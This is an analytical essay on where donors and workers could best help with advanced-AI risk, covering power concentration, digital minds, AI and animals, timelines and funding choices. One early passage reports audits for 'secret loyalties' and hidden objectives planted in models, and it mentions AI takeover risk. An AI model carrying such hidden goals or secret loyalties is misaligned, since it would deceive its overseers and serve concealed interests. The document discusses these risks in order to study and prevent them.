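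Hadshar knows of a few dozen people working on this, not all of them full-time. By September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

One intervention is to audit AI models for secret loyalties before a government or army uses them. This looks feasible, since auditors have found a hidden objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Audits would also help prevent AI takeover, because they can reveal a model's own hidden goals as well as its owner's.

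The main doubt about safeguards is that the people they are meant to restrain may have the authority to remove them. Some safeguards also only move the danger. For example, closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Publicity could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, even though it ranks the problem so highly. The small number of people working on the problem justifies adding a few well-placed people rather than hundreds.

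### Tools for collective judgment

If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, governments will have months to make decisions that once took years. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests building AI tools that help people establish facts, forecast events and negotiate. One example is a system that checks a country's compliance with an agreement without exposing its other secrets. Having such a system a few months earlier might let countries agree on safety limits before anyone builds a dangerous model.

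Only a handful of projects build tools like these, and 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred more people to try. Useful products can arrive years after the technology behind them. The technology for mRNA vaccines worked by the mid-2000s, but the Covid-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Forethought's *Project ideas* gives another reason for urgency. Until now, groups have partly depended on accurate beliefs to gain influence, and this pressure to be accurate could disappear once AI makes their decisions for them.

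Companies will probably build forecasting tools for financial traders anyway, but they are much less likely to build tools for moral reasoning or for checking treaties. Making a tool available six months earlier does the most good if an important decision is made during those six months. But better forecasting could also improve an AI system's ability to plan, which might make a takeover easier.

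### Digital minds

Computers could one day run far more minds than there are people, and the first rules for treating them might last. Factory farming may have survived partly because it was established before many people had thought about whether it was right. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) uses this comparison to argue for early work on digital minds. It also cites a survey in which experts gave a median 50% chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2050, though they may have entered the field because they already took the idea seriously.

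Birnbaum estimates that fewer than 50 people work on the problem full-time, with funding in the low millions of dollars. Some of that money is used to bring more people into the field. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund pay for research and help people change careers through the Digital Sentience Consortium. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reports that Longview's 2026 call for proposals also offered grants to start new organisations.

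AI companies could already keep copies of retired models or let a model leave a conversation. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so nobody can tell whether this makes any model better off. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* warns that the work may depend on questions that philosophers have failed to settle for decades. Birnbaum expected digital minds to be a top priority before attending a conference on them, and left doubting that today's interventions could achieve much. Public sympathy for AI may also vanish once it takes people's jobs. Keeping a copy of an old model still seems sensible, because it costs little and lets people decide later how to treat the model.

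### Animals

AI systems may soon run farms, plan menus and advise on insecticides, and later systems could inherit their values. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* counts only one organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, that works directly on making AI considerate towards animals. It had to move to Mexico to afford its rent. The main funders pooled $300,000 for a call for proposals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $2 million to $4 million for animal welfare.

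The group builds benchmarks, which are sets of test questions used to score how a model treats animals' interests. Companies could train their models to score better on them. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* reports that no leading company has adopted one, but Dickens heard from people at AI companies that one company already uses an animal welfare benchmark. Advocates have also gotten animal welfare mentioned in written policies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists it among the values Claude should weigh, and Anima International got a line on risks to non-human welfare into the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers.

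Dickens doubts that today's training methods will work on superintelligent systems. If they don't, neither a model's kindness to animals nor its obedience to people will carry over.

### Does a tiny budget make up for a smaller problem?

Dickens, whose 2025 review also called for more policy advocacy, made a short argument for funding work on AI and animals. An AI aligned with human wishes has perhaps an 80% chance of being good for animals, since almost everyone cares about them to some extent and cheap cultured meat could replace farming, which leaves a 20% chance that it is bad for them. Work on AI and animals receives much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. So if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, it does more good there than in AI safety.

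Suppose the animal work receives $5 million a year and AI safety receives $1 billion. The animal work would then be 200 times as neglected and, by Dickens's figures, a fifth as important, so the next dollar would do 40 times as much good there.

This result assumes the 1/R rule and that each doubling solves the same share of both problems. When very little has been spent on a problem, the rule gives an enormous value to the first dollar, whatever it buys. The argument also leaves out the chance that alignment fails, in which case knowing how to make an aligned AI kind to animals would make no difference.

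*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) replaced the rule with the assumption that a dollar's value varies inversely with the total cost of solving the problem. The model assumes a 12% chance that alignment succeeds and a 30% chance that an aligned AI would not be good for animals by default. It also assumes that making an alignable AI kind to animals costs between 3 and 30 times less than solving alignment (about 12 on average), and that each early dollar attracts others, multiplying its effect by between 1 and 10 (about 4 on average).

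| Assumption | Calculation | Value of a dollar for animals, relative to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of spending, 2025 argument | 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Inverse of spending, 2026 probabilities | 0.12 × 0.3 × 200 | 7 |
| Inverse of cost to solve, 2026 model | 0.12 × 0.3 × 12 × 4 | 1.7 |
| The same, if early dollars draw in no others | 0.12 × 0.3 × 12 | 0.4 |

These ratios are based on the assumption that the two solutions are equally valuable. Whether they are depends on how much animals matter and how many will exist. If only the benefit to animals counts, the animal work comes out ahead of alignment by 2.7 to 1 in the 2026 model, with a 90% range from 0.34 to 7.9. If early funding doesn't attract more funding, alignment comes out 1.5 times better even for animals.

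The new rule has the opposite fault to the old one. It credits every dollar with an equal share of the solution, regardless of how much has already been spent, so it measures average value. Dickens wanted to estimate the chance that extra money would turn failure into success, but found the mathematics awkward. The right answer probably lies between the two rules, so the animal work is a serious competitor to alignment but not clearly better.

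The 30% is also a guess. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (Dickens, 2026) puts the chance that aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) turns out well for animals at 80% if researchers find a deep solution to alignment, and at 50% if today's methods turn out to be enough. Dickens thinks the first case is twice as likely, so the weighted average is 70%, which leaves the 30%. Simon Eckerström Liedholm of the Wild Animal Initiative puts the chance of a good outcome at only about 30%, according to *AGI & Animals Symposium*, because alignment would probably lock in current human values, which allow a great deal of animal suffering. With Liedholm's figure, the 1.7 in the table becomes 4.

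### Survival multiplied by value

Digital minds and animals are two examples of how humanity could survive and still end up with a poor future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive may matter about as much as surviving. It multiplies two quantities:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F.

S is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless goals. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future's value.

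Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

In general, the second problem is S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F) times as large as the first.

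| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Relative size of the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

The answer depends heavily on F. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous world without much suffering would be nearly as good as possible might set F at 90%, and should then care more about survival. Forethought thinks such a world could still fall far short of what is possible. A higher risk of catastrophe also weakens the argument. If F is 10%, the two problems are equally large when the risk reaches 90%. MacAskill, the series' author, accepts this in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*.

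MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, add that if people prevent a catastrophe, they are most likely to be in a badly run world. For example, we might be equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. Then 95% of preventable catastrophes would be in the badly run world. Preventing a catastrophe would save a future with an average F of 1.9%, compared with 10% across the two worlds, which cuts the value of survival work to about a fifth.

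But a problem's size is a poor guide to what the next dollar achieves. Nobody knows what the best feasible future would look like or how to bring it about, so aiming for it has to score low on tractability. In *Supplement*, a repost of joint work with Trammell, MacAskill (2026) guesses that improving surviving futures is about 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these guesses make the next dollar 10 to 1,000 times as valuable when spent on improving surviving futures. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that the two priorities are at least roughly comparable, which is more believable than the multiple their guesses imply.

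They also explain why tractability might be so low. Based on the value the American government usually places on a life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies, but hardly anyone would pay for a fair division of resources beyond the solar system. This lack of demand makes the work neglected, but it also makes political support hard to win. A company can do alignment research alone, while rights for AI systems or rules for outer space require laws and often treaties. Such work may also take too long to develop, so it looks more promising if AGI is more than three years away.

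### A suffering-focused objection

The model assumes that F is positive. People with a suffering-focused view, who prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, may doubt this. If F were −10%, raising survival from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value of the future from −8% to −10%.

*Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Vinding, 2018) questions whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI. Vinding argues that people who discuss superintelligence confuse thinking ability with the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, energy and the rest of the economy. Most engines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even a brilliant designer could double their efficiency only once or twice. Vinding therefore doubts that clever software would lead to runaway growth.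 He also thinks altruists don't think enough about what they give up by choosing AI, and he wants more research into which risks matter most, including risks that nobody has thought of yet.

Some of these arguments now look weaker. Vinding doubted that machines learning by trial and error would come much closer to the full range of human abilities, but such training has since helped produce systems that solve famous open problems in mathematics. Physical limits may still slow an AI-driven economy, but an AI system could take control of existing machines without making them more efficient. The argument about opportunity cost is stronger. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has no reason to accept a ranking that treats human survival as the most important goal, though they might still choose to work on preventing AI futures that contain extreme suffering.

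### Can these problems wait?

People who put takeover first often reply that a takeover would prevent every other good outcome. Birnbaum agrees that digital minds can't have a good future unless people first reduce the risk of catastrophe. How much this matters depends on the chance of avoiding takeover. Work that pays off only if takeover is avoided keeps 80% of its value if that chance is 80%, and 12% if it is 12%. Even at 12%, a large enough advantage in neglectedness could outweigh the lost value.

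Others expect aligned AI to solve the remaining problems. Dickens argues that there is little benefit in working on digital minds or moral mistakes now if advanced AI can help with them later. If society locks in its values before AI can help, he sees little hope that a few people could solve these problems first in a few years. Early work therefore helps only if timelines are long enough for it to succeed but too short to put it off. Dickens would rather slow AI down, which gives people more time for all these problems, but he makes an exception for animals because he sees things that can be done for them now.

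The dilemma is less convincing where partial progress helps. Even if a future AI works out which systems are conscious, people will have to decide whether to believe it, and Birnbaum points out that they may need to have done much of the work themselves. The dilemma hardly applies to power concentration. An AI loyal to a dictator will not help remove him, so the safeguards have to be in place first.

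The remaining objection is that nobody knows what to do. MacAskill replies that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, until research and new organisations made it tractable. He suggests starting with small versions of the later problems, such as who may mine asteroids or which values today's models should have. But AI safety is a single example, chosen because it succeeded, and the field took more than ten years to grow.

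Of the four problems, power concentration has the strongest case for more people now, because the work is urgent and audits for secret loyalties also guard against AI takeover. Suppose that 40 people work on it and 1,000 on alignment and control, that the two problems are equally important, and that doubling the effort on power concentration achieves only a fifth as much as doubling it on alignment and control. One more person would still do five times as much good working on power concentration, and it would remain the better choice until about 200 people worked on it.

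## What should a donor or a worker choose now, and how much depends on timing?

Safeguards against a power grab have to be in place before anyone builds the AI systems that would make one possible. Most other work on AI has a deadline too, so the choice between interventions depends partly on how much time is left.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

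By November the group had changed its mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather have on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

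Lifland and colleagues draw their main evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, and they don't yet know why the model was wrong. These forecasts have changed a lot within a year and could easily change again.

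*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and data stays roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence.

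Other forecasts fall between these two or are shorter than both. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down.

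Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found quicker ways to test them. Narayanan (2026) adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the view of AI as a normal technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

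### How long each intervention takes to pay off

Slow work loses more of its value when time is short. The table compares two forecasts loosely based on Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. The short forecast gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2031. The long forecast gives 5%, 20% and 30% for the same dates. The 2028 figures come from the debate, and the rest are invented. The table assumes that work is useless if it isn't ready before transformative AI arrives.

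| When the work starts to help | Examples | Value kept, short forecast | Value kept, long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Monitoring today's AI agents, lobbying by an existing group | 85% | 95% |
| End of 2028 | A new research organisation | 50% | 80% |
| End of 2031 | Doctoral training, reform of government agencies | 25% | 70% |

To be equally worthwhile, work that starts to help at the end of 2031 must be 3.4 times as valuable as work that helps by mid-2027 on the short forecast, but only 1.4 times as valuable on the long one. For work that is ready by the end of 2028, the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6, which is less than the usual uncertainty about tractability. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that either one makes a workable plan urgent.

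People who agree with Kapoor and colleagues would reject the table's assumption. If hospitals, courts and power companies take decades to adapt, work on resilience and institutional reform stays useful long after a laboratory builds the first superhuman system. That work would lose most of its value only if the system could take control before institutions affected the outcome.

Timelines can also determine whether an intervention is a good idea. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, discusses two measures that are attractive if danger is close: extreme security at AI companies and compulsory testing by outsiders. If danger is decades away, they slow useful progress for years, and companies may abandon the security measures because their staff find them so unpleasant. Disagreement about timelines affects proposals for a pause too. Lifland and colleagues want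 an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

### Giving now or later

With logarithmic returns, money held back while yearly spending rises fivefold does a fifth as much good. To do equal good, it would have to grow fivefold, or pay for work five times as tractable. In general,

value of giving later / value of giving now = (growth of the money × rise in tractability × chance that it isn't too late) / rise in yearly spending.

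| Case | Growth of the money | Rise in tractability | Chance it isn't too late | Rise in spending | Giving later, relative to now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only spending changes | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.20 |
| The donor also learns much more | 1.1 | 3 | 90% | 5 | 0.59 |
| The same, but spending only doubles | 1.1 | 3 | 90% | 2 | 1.49 |

If AI safety funding grew fivefold from its estimated $1.8 billion in 2026, it would reach $9 billion a year. Pollard reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the wealth of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy for all causes. Since $9 billion is about a quarter of that, a doubling or tripling is more plausible than fivefold growth.

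A single charity's budget can grow by much more. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The $100,000 that could go to either year would increase this year's funding by 9%, but next year's by only 1%. At the time, a betting market's median date for Anthropic's listing was June 2027, and people were discussing a $300 billion valuation. The company listed seven months before that date, at five times the value, which strengthens the argument for giving early. But many employees' shares are locked up until spring, so a gift this winter still arrives before most of theirs.

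Organisations also need time to grow. Suppose a group of five people can at most double its staff each year without losing quality. It could have 40 people in three years if it starts now, but only 20 if it waits a year for the money. An early gift would therefore double the team that later donors can support.

Kaufman's argument is weaker for work that the new donors will avoid. If they won't pay for protests, spending on protests won't rise, so their arrival is no reason to fund protests sooner. The better reason to hurry is that Britain plans to negotiate its Manchester Compact during 2027, and a group that wants to influence the text needs staff before governments settle it. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, thinks the opportunity to slow AI down will be short and that grassroots groups need money within weeks rather than months. Gates founded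 one such group, and the groups wrote most of the descriptions in the article.

The case for waiting is that donors will know more later. By the end of 2027 they will have seen whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts were right and what the new Congress did. They may also be able to spend large sums on useful research done by AI systems.

Waiting also protects against a crash in AI shares. Chen heard an estimate of 10% for a collapse within two years. Suppose safety spending would fall by half after a collapse and rise fivefold otherwise. The expected value of a dollar held back is then 0.9 × 1/5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38 of a dollar given now, almost twice the 0.20 in the first row of the table. Giving now is still better in this example, but a large funder has good reason to keep a reserve outside AI companies, because its own giving makes its next dollar less valuable. This reason hardly applies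 to a small donor, whose giving has little effect on the field's total.

### A donor with $100,000

Suppose a donor has $100,000 and four candidates. One is a large technical nonprofit. Another is a new project with a few staff. The others are a lobbying group and a managed fund, which would pass the gift to a small project of its choice. All the estimates are invented. One unit is a millionth of the total risk from AI, and

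value = doublings × units per doubling × net chance of helping × chance that nobody else would have paid.

The net chance of helping is the chance that the work helps minus the chance that it does equal harm. The donor wants each option to cost the same after tax and can't deduct a gift to the lobbying group, so that group receives $70,000. The fund spends 5% on its own costs.

| | Technical nonprofit | New project | Lobbying group | Managed fund |
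|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's budget | $30 million | $300,000 | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Amount it receives | $100,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 | $95,000 |
| Doublings | 0.0048 | 0.415 | 0.098 | 0.397 |
| Units per doubling | 5,000 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Net chance of helping | 80% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Chance nobody else would have paid | 50% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Value in units | 10 | 25 | 21 | 29 |

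The fund ranks first because its managers choose projects better than the donor does. But its lead is small, and changing one assumption can put another option ahead.

| Single change | Technical nonprofit | New project | Lobbying group | Managed fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 21 | **29** |
| Doubling the nonprofit's budget removes 2% of the risk, not 0.5% | **38** | 25 | 21 | 29 |
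| The donor knows the new project's founders and gives it a 40% chance | 10 | **40** | 21 | 29 |
| Lobbying has a 10% chance of doing harm, not 30% | 10 | 25 | **42** | 29 |
| New donors would have paid for 60% of the fund's grants, not 30% | 10 | **25** | 21 | 17 |
| Small projects have a 50% chance of being too late | 10 | 12 | **21** | 15 |

Any of the four can come first. Timing matters because a small project needs a year or two to become useful, while the lobbying group already has a bill to work on.

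The donor can check some of these assumptions with a few phone calls, by asking people who have worked with the founders what they are like, or asking the nonprofit whether a foundation will fill its budget anyway. But nobody can say with confidence how much doubling alignment research would reduce risk. A donor without special knowledge of any project or bill has a good reason to choose the fund, if it pays out quickly and has more good applications than it can fund. Someone who knows a capable founder whom the large funders have overlooked should probably back that founder directly.

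### Can outside donors do two to five times as well?

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a striking offer. It says that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of its main partner, Good Ventures. It gives four reasons:

- Good Ventures won't support some excellent groups, including some conservative ones.
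- Many groups, especially in policy, want money from several sources, so an outside dollar can allow them to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures.
- Other donors can correct the main funders' mistakes. Coefficient Giving was slow to expand technical grants, for instance, and was glad that another fund had already begun.
- The whole field has too little money.

The last reason can't explain the multiple, which compares the value of other donors' money with that of Good Ventures' own marginal grant. If every part of the field is short of money, both are valuable.

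Matching explains less than it seems to, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a group does v times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar that brings in a matching dollar produces 2v units of good, but the matching dollar would have produced 1 unit elsewhere, so the gain is 2v − 1. If v is 1, the gain is 1 and the match adds nothing. A gain of 2 requires v to be 1.5, and a gain of 5 requires v to be 3. For gains that large, the recommended group has to be considerably better than the marginal grant even without the match, which is most plausible where Good Ventures refuses to give at all.

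Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the range, and its staff judge both sides of the comparison. However, Benjamin Todd separately estimated that groups in the main funder's gaps faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high, which supports the lower part of the range. Both estimates are at least a year old, and the field's spending has more than tripled since then. The ratio could have moved either way, because some of the gaps have closed but Good Ventures' marginal grant may also have become less valuable as its giving grew.

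The donor with $100,000 can't get this personal advice, because Coefficient Giving offers it only to people who give at least $250,000 a year. Smaller donors can still use the same reasoning by asking a group which funders have ruled out funding it, and why.

### Advisers with something to gain

Almost everyone who knows enough to advise a donor also has a stake in the donor's choice. Coefficient Giving advises donors on gifts to groups that it may also fund, so its recommendations can save it money. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) combines a list of recommended charities with an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa, which Mowshowitz helps to run. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence while announcing a new nonprofit that will work on it. These interests are all disclosed, and people usually start organisations because they already believe in the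 work. But a donor should give more weight to advice that goes against the adviser's interests, such as a charity's statement that it doesn't need more money this year.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* predicts that people who got rich at AI companies will favour charities that suit their own views, and that many will still own shares in the companies those charities ought to criticise. It notes that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave away their stake in Anthropic to avoid this conflict. Small donors who own no shares in AI companies can be especially useful to a watchdog, because their money doesn't compromise its independence.

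### A worker's options

The counterfactual value of taking a job can be written as a formula:

contribution per year = value of the post × (worker's quality − what the post would get without them).

"What the post would get without them" is the chance that someone else fills the post, multiplied by that person's quality. The table applies this to a hypothetical capable generalist and a hypothetical outstanding researcher with less skill in politics and management, both of whom have offers of every kind. A typical researcher's year at a nonprofit counts as 1.

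| Option | Value of the post | Quality without the worker | Generalist's quality | Generalist's contribution | Researcher's quality | Researcher's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team at an AI company | 3 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 2.0 | **3.15** |
| Research at a nonprofit | 1 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 1.37 |
| Technical post in government | 2 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
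| Grantmaking | 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | **1.20** | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Earning to donate | – | – | – | 0.20 | – | 0.60 |

For the last row, a year of research costs $300,000, and there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have paid for it. The generalist gives $100,000 a year and the researcher gives $300,000.

The researcher is less than twice as good at research as the generalist, but contributes seven times as much at the company, because the company would easily have found someone nearly as good as the generalist. Replaceability therefore matters most for typical candidates in popular jobs. The table leaves out what the displaced candidate does next, which could add to the worker's contribution.

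Grantmaking suits the generalist because grantmakers are scarce, but this depends on the generalist's judgement, and few people have tested theirs. If the generalist's quality as a grantmaker were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the contribution would fall from 1.20 to zero. The generalist would learn more from a short trial or part-time grant reviewing than from further thought about the field's needs.

Earning to donate looks like a weak option here because people are scarcer than money. It makes more sense for someone whose skills don't suit the other jobs, or who will fund political work that foundations can't support.

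Timing changes this ranking less than personal fit does. Suppose the generalist can start at a nonprofit in three months but needs nine months to enter government. The nonprofit is the better choice only if transformative AI is less than about 14 months away. A path that begins with a five-year doctorate is much more sensitive to timing. On the short forecast used earlier, transformative AI has roughly a 75% chance of arriving before the student finishes.

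### Should a safety researcher join an AI company?

Supporters of joining an AI company point out that its staff can study the most advanced models before anyone else and can argue for more computing power for safety. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a few employees will decide how to test and monitor it, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Critics reply that the company would have paid for much of this work anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a company that funds as much safety research as its commercial interests require, since dangerous products damage its brand. If a new employee supplies some of that research, the company can spend less on the rest, and the total amount of research hardly changes. More ambitious research and policy advocacy can do more, because they add something the company wouldn't have funded or change what the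 public and governments demand of it.

In the example, the outstanding researcher contributes 3.15 at the company and 1.37 at the nonprofit. The nonprofit is the better choice if the company cuts its other safety work by more than about 57% of what the researcher adds. A cut that large seems likely if the researcher's work makes products more reliable, and unlikely if the work is testing that might delay a profitable release.

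The researcher might also help the company build dangerous AI sooner. If that harm exceeds about 1.8 units a year, the nonprofit is the better choice, and if it exceeds 3.15, joining the company does more harm than good. People who agree with Lifland and colleagues that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher will estimate the harm as high, while those who think a careful company makes the others safer will estimate it as low or even see a benefit. Outsiders will find this disagreement hard to settle, and company employees are not neutral judges, because much of their pay may be in shares that would lose value in a long pause.

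The case for joining is therefore strongest for an exceptional researcher whose work the company wouldn't otherwise do, and weakest for a typical applicant to a large team. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask whether the team's findings have ever delayed a release and whether its members may publish results that embarrass the company.
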